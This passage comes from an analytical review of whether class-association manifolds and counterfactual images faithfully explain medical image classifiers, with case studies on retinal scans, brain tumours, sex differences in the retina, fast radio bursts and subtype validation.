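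Using the target classifier as D_c would increase this risk, because training would directly reward the decoder for any pattern that changes the classifier's output, visible or not. In the reported experiments, the decoder was trained against D_c, and the ResNet50 was used afterwards to evaluate the results. A pattern that fools one network doesn't always fool another, so evaluating with a separate network makes the swap results more credible, even though this setup ties the manifold less closely to the classifier.

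A decoder can also change visible features that the classifier ignores. Diabetic macular edema often thickens the retina and fills it with pockets of fluid. A decoder that learned from diagnoses will remove both, even if the classifier responds only to the fluid. The weighted heat map doesn't solve this. Each step along the path has one weight for the whole image, so if both features change in the same step, the map highlights both.

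Restoring one change at a time would separate the effects of the fluid and the swelling. Suppose removing both lowers the classifier's probability of DME from 0.95 to 0.05. If restoring only the swelling gives 0.06 and restoring only the fluid gives 0.93, the classifier depends almost entirely on the fluid. The edited images need to look natural at the joins, or the objection to masking applies here too.

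Kelly and colleagues edit images without a generator. They start from an image that the classifier labels healthy and find the most similar image that it labels diseased. A separate tool has already identified a minimal set of pixels in the second image that is enough for the "diseased" label. They then gradually move the pixel values in a small area of the healthy image towards the values in that set. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger area. On brain scans and photographs of skin, the edited images stayed closer to the originals than images edited by generative methods did.

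The result need not look like a real tumour, because the method transfers brightness values but not the shape they formed. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they think a medically meaningless edit that changes the diagnosis is exactly what an audit should find. Their method still has the masking problem, because the tool that selects the pixels works by covering parts of the image, usually with zeros. The method also explains images one at a time and doesn't map the classes.

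Another solution is to use the generator as the classifier. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model that reconstructs an image under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest error. The same model can redraw a melanoma as healthy skin, so the explanation comes from the model that made the decision. This approach doesn't explain an existing classifier, such as a ResNet50 that a hospital already uses.

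### Testing the classifier's mistakes

The most direct test uses inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because the two accounts make different predictions about them. With y for the true label and m, r and b for the map, readout and classifier as before, the score is

A_err = P( r(m(x)) = b(x) | b(x) ≠ y ).

The score is 0 for a map that perfectly reproduces the true labels and 1 for one that perfectly reproduces the classifier's. For a fair test of the map, the readout should be trained on the classifier's labels.

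The published figures barely constrain this score. The ResNet50 in the 2023 preprint classified about 94.5 per cent of the retinal test scans correctly, making 55 mistakes in 1,000. The random forest in the 2024 paper labelled 95.6 per cent correctly from the class-associated codes, making 44 mistakes in 1,000. If both figures apply to the same classifier, the forest and the ResNet50 could agree on anywhere from 90.1 to 98.9 per cent of all scans, and on anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent of the 55 that the ResNet50 got wrong.

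Fifty-five scans would give only a rough estimate, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way if the true value were 50 per cent. But Xie and colleagues left about 76,000 of the original training scans unused. Many of these come from the same patients as the scans they used, so the classifier will make fewer mistakes on them. Even so, an error rate of 1 per cent would provide about 760 mistakes to study.

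### Planting a shortcut

A researcher can also create a classifier that relies on a known feature. In the retinal case, they could add a tick to most of the drusen scans in a training set, then train one classifier on this altered set and another on the original scans. Adding a tick to normal scans would confirm that only the first classifier relies on it.

In the images used to build the manifolds, the tick should appear on a random half of the scans in every class. If it appeared mainly on drusen scans, a manifold that learns from true labels would probably include it, whichever classifier it is supposed to explain. With the random split, the decoder can still learn to draw the tick, but the true labels provide no reason to put it in the class-associated code. A faithful method should put the tick in that code for the first classifier and not for the second, while a manifold of the data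 would look the same for both.

Joshi and colleagues similarly compared a hair-colour classifier trained on biased data with one trained on all suitable faces. The 2023 and 2024 papers on class association embedding contain no comparable result.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two counterfactuals meant to turn a face from "not smiling" to "smiling". One changes the mouth, while the other leaves it the same and makes a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier may rely on the watermark. The study calls the second a false counterfactual because the feature that should determine the label hasn't changed. But it may describe the classifier more faithfully than the first, and a generator that kept every watermark fixed would have hidden the problem.

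Hospitals can colour the map by scanner or hospital instead of by diagnosis to look for shortcuts that nobody planted. *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI* recommends this for learned representations in general, because images may group by site or device even when a model's accuracy looks good. If the class-associated codes separate by scanner, the map contains information about the scanner, but only testing the classifier can show whether it uses that information.

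### Randomising the classifier

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two further checks. One replaces the classifier's trained weights with random values, either all at once or layer by layer. The other retrains the classifier on shuffled labels. In both cases the explanation should change substantially, because the altered classifier lacks what the original learned from the true labels. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be uninformative.

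Some popular heat maps partly fail the first check. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a plant-disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. Randomising the final classification layer left Grad-CAM heat maps with a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the originals. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was still 0.75, and it was 0.81 after the last block of feature layers was randomised too. It fell to 0.32 only when further layers were randomised. Much of a SmoothGrad map therefore came from outlines and textures in the photograph, not from what the classifier had learned about disease.

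The result can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that heat maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but their structural similarity to the originals fell to about 0.5.

These studies tested heat maps, but *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out that the check applies to any type of explanation with a suitable measure of similarity. In class association embedding, if the encoder, decoder and D_c learn only from the dataset's labels, without the classifier or its outputs, randomising the classifier can't affect them, so the manifold fails the check by construction. Every code and every image decoded at a fixed point would stay the same, as would a heat map that compares the original scan with an image decoded from a fixed reference code. Only the point at which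 the label changes and the weights in the weighted heat map depend on the classifier.

An untrained network can also produce a plausible explanation. In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) trained a classifier to identify 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes, and it was 93.1 per cent accurate. A standard method of ranking the genes by influence recovered well-known markers of the tissues in which tumours start. The top genes matched 54 known biological signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes of similar activity. But rankings from untrained networks and a simple ranking by average activity also matched known biology significantly better than those random genes did.

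These rankings differed when tested on the trained classifier. Grundy replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured the fall in the classifier's margin, which reflects how strongly it favours the right answer. The margin fell by 28.6 units with the trained network's ranking, 19.9 with an untrained network's and 17.1 with the ranking by average activity. Replacing random genes of similar activity lowered it by less than 1. Much of the apparent success therefore came from choosing highly active genes, and the trained network added a smaller but clear improvement.

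This weakens two arguments for class-association manifold learning. SIAT reports that the extracted patterns aligned closely with established medical knowledge, and that experts in blind evaluations preferred the method's explanations by a large margin. Both results suggest that the manifold describes the diseases well, but a manifold built without the classifier could achieve the same. Experts would also probably like an explanation less if it correctly showed that a classifier relied on a tick.

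## Have such manifolds revealed patterns that nobody had labelled?

A class-associated manifold may recover a fact that doctors know but the training labels leave out, such as the link between drusen and CNV, and there is some evidence that this happens. It may also expose a flaw in the classifier or its data, such as reliance on a mark that one scanner prints. Related tools have a good record of exposing such flaws. A manifold could also lead to a new discovery, but no independent group appears to have confirmed a subtype first seen on a class-associated manifold.

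### Drusen beside the path to CNV

Xie and colleagues trained class association embedding on four labels that contain no information about how the conditions are related. In the resulting plots, the drusen scans lay beside the path from the normal scans to the CNV scans. They saw this as agreeing with medical knowledge, because eyes with drusen can go on to develop CNV. The pattern appears in a PCA plot in their 2023 preprint and in t-SNE plots of the training and test scans in the 2024 paper.

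PCA and t-SNE distort distances in different ways, so a pattern that appears in both is unlikely to come from the projection alone. The match between training and test scans is weaker evidence, because the same encoder produced both sets of codes and would put similar scans in similar places even if the arrangement of the classes were meaningless.

They judged the adjacency by eye and don't report any distances in the eight-dimensional space. A simple measure would compare the detour through a class with the direct route. If d is the distance between the average codes of two classes, then

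detour(X) = [d(normal, X) + d(X, CNV)] / d(normal, CNV).

A class exactly on the straight line between normal and CNV scores 1. If all four classes were equally far apart, as under full neural collapse, drusen and DME would both score 2. Suppose normal and CNV are 10 units apart, drusen is 6 from normal and 5 from CNV, and DME is 9 from normal and 8 from CNV. Drusen then scores 1.1 and DME 1.7, which would support the finding. Since distances between codes have no guaranteed meaning, a further check would be to decode the path from normal to CNV in many eyes and count how often the classifier outputs "drusen" or "DME" along it.

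Even if drusen were measured to lie closer than DME to the path from normal to CNV, that could be luck. Only those two classes can lie beside the path, so in a random arrangement drusen would be the closer one half the time. A stricter reading considers all six statements of the form "X lies between normal and Y" that are possible with three diseases. If a random arrangement made exactly one of them true, it would be the medically correct one a sixth of the time. Neither probability is small enough to be convincing. Retraining the networks from ten random starting points would help, because the chance of drusen coming out closer all ten times by luck is only 1 in 1,024.

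Retraining would rule out an accident of training, but the pattern might still reflect how the eyes look rather than how the disease develops. Drusen and CNV often occur together, so many scans labelled CNV probably show drusen too. An encoder that arranges scans by their visible contents would then put drusen between normal and CNV even if drusen never led to CNV. Doctors know about the progression from drusen to CNV because they have followed patients over time. The labels contain no such follow-up, so the map is consistent with the progression but could not have established it.

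### Tumours that grow along a path

Similarly, Xie and colleagues compare a pattern in their graph of test images from the brain-tumour study to the progression of the disease. Each dot represents a group of images and is marked with the share that contain a tumour. Dots with mostly normal images lie towards the left edge, and the share with tumours rises towards the right.

Almost any map that separates two classes would look like this, with a tumour share of 0 for dots deep inside the normal region, 1 for dots deep inside the tumour region, and something in between for the mixed dots near the border. The generated images are more informative. Xie and colleagues took two normal images at random, decoded a series for each along a route through the graph, and saw tumours appear and become more pronounced. The labels recorded only whether an image showed a tumour, so they did not supply this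 gradual change.

However, the route could follow the position of the slice rather than the growth of a tumour over time. All the patients in the two BraTS collections have brain tumours, so the "normal" images are presumably slices that miss the tumour. A slice near a tumour's edge shows a small patch of it, and a slice through the middle shows a large one. Comparing each image's position on the graph with its slice number would be an easy check.

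### Subtypes and expert ratings in 2026

SIAT lists "subtype distributions" among the insights that class-association manifold learning offers doctors, but its notice doesn't name any subtypes. The abstract of *Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* says that the method helps extract "medical-compliant knowledge" that was unknown during training. This most naturally means knowledge that doctors already had but the labels left out, like the link between drusen and CNV, rather than a medical discovery.

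Recovering known subtypes from coarse labels is still useful, because a method that does this reliably might also find unknown ones. To judge its reliability, readers need both the number of patterns it proposed and the number that matched existing knowledge. If eight of ten proposed subtypes are already known, the other two deserve a follow-up study, but if only eight of a hundred are known, a randomly chosen new one is probably a chance result.

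The blind expert ratings raise a similar problem, because SIAT reports that the experts preferred the method but gives neither the number of raters nor their scores. The number matters because if 12 experts with no preference each had to choose between two methods, there would be about a 7 per cent chance that at least nine chose the new one.

In a study by Singla and colleagues (2023), described in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), 12 radiology residents assessed explanations of a chest X-ray classifier, including images from a GAN. They rated how understandable the explanations were, how well they justified the decision, the quality of the images, whether the patient's identity was preserved, and overall helpfulness. Singla and colleagues also included a condition with no explanation, because a preference between two explanations can't show whether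 either is better than none. Only their counterfactual images significantly improved the residents' understanding of the classifier's decision compared with that condition.

### Exposing flaws by clustering heat maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known discovery of a hidden flaw, which came from clustering heat maps. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The method computes a heat map for every image of one class and shrinks the heat maps to a common small size. It then links each heat map to the ones most similar to it and splits the resulting network into clusters by cutting it where there are few links. Images end up in the same cluster if the classifier finds its evidence in similar places, even if the images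 look different.

They applied it to an older, non-neural image classifier trained on a public collection of photographs. In some clusters for the class "horse", the heat maps centred on the horse and rider. In another, they highlighted a corner of the picture that contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. The test photographs came from the same collection and some had the tag too, so the classifier's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

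Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the cluster, which only helped them decide what to test.

The method works best when the shortcut stays in one place. Some differences between X-ray sources, such as exposure, affect the whole image and would not form a distinctive spot on a heat map. A class-associated code might capture exposure more easily, because its decoder can brighten or darken an entire image.

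Later work has added ways to correct such flaws. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) start from suspicious groups of images or features, label the images affected by an artefact with limited help from experts, and then train the classifier to stop relying on it. They tested this on four medical datasets, with both planted and naturally occurring artefacts, using a vision transformer and older networks.

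An activation atlas is a map of a classifier's features that people can search for flaws. To make the first ones, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019, *Activation Atlas*) collected features from about a million photographs, arranged them with UMAP, averaged the features in each cell of a grid, and generated a synthetic picture of each average. In the part of the atlas associated with "great white shark", they noticed something that looked like the stitching on a baseball. They found that adding a small picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could change the label to "great white shark". Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*) apply the technique to microscope images of tissue.

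In all the successful cases, someone noticed an odd pattern and then edited an input to see whether the classifier responded. The graph of predictions by Liu and colleagues exposed a different kind of flaw, wrong labels in the data, which were checked by looking at the photographs. A class-associated manifold has the decoder needed to edit inputs, but the 2023 and 2024 papers don't report a previously unknown flaw in any of the classifiers they explain.

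### Can people spot a bias in a series of images?

These discoveries depended on experienced researchers who were looking for problems. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked whether ordinary users can find a classifier's biases, and whether generated images help them. They created pictures of two kinds of abstract animal built from blocks. The two kinds differed mainly in leg position, but the researchers could also vary other attributes, such as colour, between them. Because they controlled the pictures, they could measure how much each attribute affected the classifier and check users' answers against those measurements.

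The study had 240 participants. One group saw series of counterfactuals, in which the same animal changed gradually as the classifier's score rose or fell. Another saw explanations based on concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network. The baseline group saw ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's output, with no explanation. The baseline group did better than the concept group. The counterfactual group did about as well as the baseline group overall, but identified some attributes more accurately.

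This result is a reason for caution about the decoded paths in class association embedding, which are also counterfactual series. Looking at twenty retinal scans sorted by their probability of drusen might teach a doctor almost as much as watching one eye change along a decoded path. The comparison probably understates the decoder's value, because the block animals are simple and differ in only a few ways. In real eyes, dozens of irrelevant differences between patients could hide the relevant one, and holding the eye fixed would then help more. But a real decoder also makes mistakes that a user may take for evidence. A user study with biases planted in retinal scans, and sorted real scans as the baseline, would settle which effect is larger.

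### Attributes that doctors had not described

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) come closer to new knowledge in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They used StylEx, the generator trained together with a classifier, on eight prediction tasks with chest X-rays and photographs of the back or outside of the eye. They first checked that a classifier could do each task. They then extracted the attributes that most affected the classifier and showed a panel of experts from several fields how each attribute changed a set of images.

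The panel recognised many of the attributes as established signs of disease, such as particular types of cataract or an enlarged heart. Others were confounders, which help to predict the label without being part of the disease. Eye make-up, for example, made a classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin, probably because women wear more make-up and also have lower haemoglobin on average. Underexposure in chest X-rays made a classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, possibly because the sickest patients are harder to X-ray well. Other attributes, including differences between the retinas of men and women, were physiologically plausible but absent from the literature.

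The panel's judgement prevents the most obvious errors but can't establish that an attribute is real. Experts can often think of a plausible mechanism after seeing a pattern, and an attribute that looks physiological may have a social or technical cause that nobody on the panel considered. Lang and colleagues present the new attributes as hypotheses for further research and say that their method isn't designed to infer causes.

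Research on sex differences in the retina shows how the next step can work. Neural networks could tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but ophthalmologists could not. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked at heat maps from such a network and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes differed. Nine showed significant differences in a separate set of images, and five of those did so again in another new set. For example, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance at telling a patient's sex and became significantly better at it.

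This is a real discovery that began with an explanation of a classifier, though it came from heat maps and not from a manifold. Nine of the 14 hypotheses failed at one stage or the other, even though people had chosen them after carefully studying the network. That gives a rough idea of how many plausible patterns survive, and a subtype that someone notices on a manifold deserves similar scepticism until it passes a test on new data.

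### Radio bursts that may repeat

Fast radio bursts suit this approach well because astronomers can check a proposed pattern by waiting for more bursts. These are brief, bright radio signals, most of them from distant galaxies. Astronomers have seen some sources burst many times, but most only once. Those seen once may still repeat, if their other bursts are too faint or too far apart for the telescope to catch. The label "non-repeater" therefore means "not yet seen to repeat", and a classifier that seems to mistake one of these sources for a repeater may be right.

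In *Using Deep Learning for Robust Classification of Fast Radio Bursts*, Arni, Blanco and Prabhu (2025) trained a supervised variational autoencoder on 570 bursts from a single telescope, 94 of them from repeating sources. The encoder compresses measurements such as brightness, duration and frequency range into a short code. Three losses train the model to rebuild the measurements from the code, keep the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution, and predict from the code whether the source repeats. Because the classifier predicts directly from the code, the map describes this classifier by construction, as in ICAM-reg.

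Repeaters and non-repeaters separated on the resulting map. The excess dispersion measure and two numbers describing the shape of the burst's spectrum distinguished them most. Dispersion measure is the amount of free electrons the signal has passed through, and the excess is the part the Milky Way doesn't account for. Four bursts labelled as non-repeaters resembled repeaters in the model, and earlier studies had already flagged two of them.

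That overlap is weaker support than it sounds, since some earlier lists of candidates were very long. Chen, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Uncloaking hidden repeating fast radio bursts with unsupervised machine learning*, applied UMAP to bursts from the same telescope and proposed 188 of 474 apparent non-repeaters as candidate repeaters. Four sources picked at random from those 474 would include at least two of the candidates about half the time. The studies also share most of their data, so quirks in that data could affect their results in the same way.

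The dispersion measure is another reason for caution. Arni and colleagues removed each burst's sky position and time, because these could identify known repeaters. But bursts from one source pass through nearly the same electrons, so their dispersion measures are almost identical and could also identify the source. The team split the bursts into five parts with equal shares of repeaters, and used each part in turn to test a model trained on the others. Unless each source's bursts were kept in the same part, the model could recognise a repeater in the test part from another of its bursts in training. That would raise the model's measured accuracy and might exaggerate the importance of the dispersion measure. Splitting by source would avoid the problem, just as splitting retinal scans by patient does.

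A second burst from one of the four candidates would confirm that the source repeats, even if the model is flawed. It would support the map only if the candidates repeated more often than other non-repeaters that astronomers had watched for as long. The absence of a second burst would be weak evidence that any single candidate doesn't repeat, because a source might repeat only once in several years.

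### Confirming a proposed subtype

A disease subtype is harder to confirm than a repeating source, because no single observation can confirm it. Dacon, Minard and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Informed Cohort Discovery (MICD)*, look for high-risk subgroups among people labelled free of coronary heart disease. They choose clinically relevant measurements, map the people with UMAP and cluster them by proximity. A person labelled disease-free may lie close to people with the disease because of early disease, a missed diagnosis, or just a similar age and weight. Only following such people over time, or examining their arteries, could distinguish these explanations.

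In a review of patient clustering, Long (2026) warns that clusters in insurance claims and health records can reflect where the data came from instead of real differences between patients. The results also depend on the method, and there is often no definitive outcome to check them against. Few clustering studies have changed clinical practice. Long proposes a five-layer framework for validating clusters and a reporting standard called CREST.

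A common mistake is to test whether clusters differ using the same numbers that defined them. If a researcher splits a single bell-shaped group at its midpoint, the averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. A significance test between two clusters of class-associated codes would therefore come out positive whether or not the subtypes are real. Evidence for real subtypes has to come from something the encoder never used, such as the patients' later outcomes.

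If a manifold divided the drusen scans into two groups, the researchers would first retrain the networks several times and check that the groups contained mostly the same eyes each time. They would colour the map by scanner and hospital, and describe the difference between the groups using features a grader could measure without the model. Then they would fix the encoder and the dividing line, apply both to new patients from other hospitals, and count how many eyes in each group later developed CNV.

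A clear difference in that count would be encouraging, but the groups might only reflect something doctors already measure. In this invented example, each group has 100 eyes, and each cell shows how many eyes out of the total develop CNV.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Large drusen | 28 of 80 | 7 of 20 |
| Small drusen | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All eyes | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

Eyes in group A develop CNV twice as often. But the rate is 35 per cent for large drusen and 10 per cent for small drusen in both groups, so once a doctor knows the size of the drusen, knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction. The manifold would have recovered a known risk factor that was missing from the labels. If eyes in group A still had a higher rate among patients with drusen of the same size, and a second hospital found the same, the subtype would be new and potentially useful. Doctors would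 also want to know whether it should change their decisions, for example by identifying patients who need more frequent scans.
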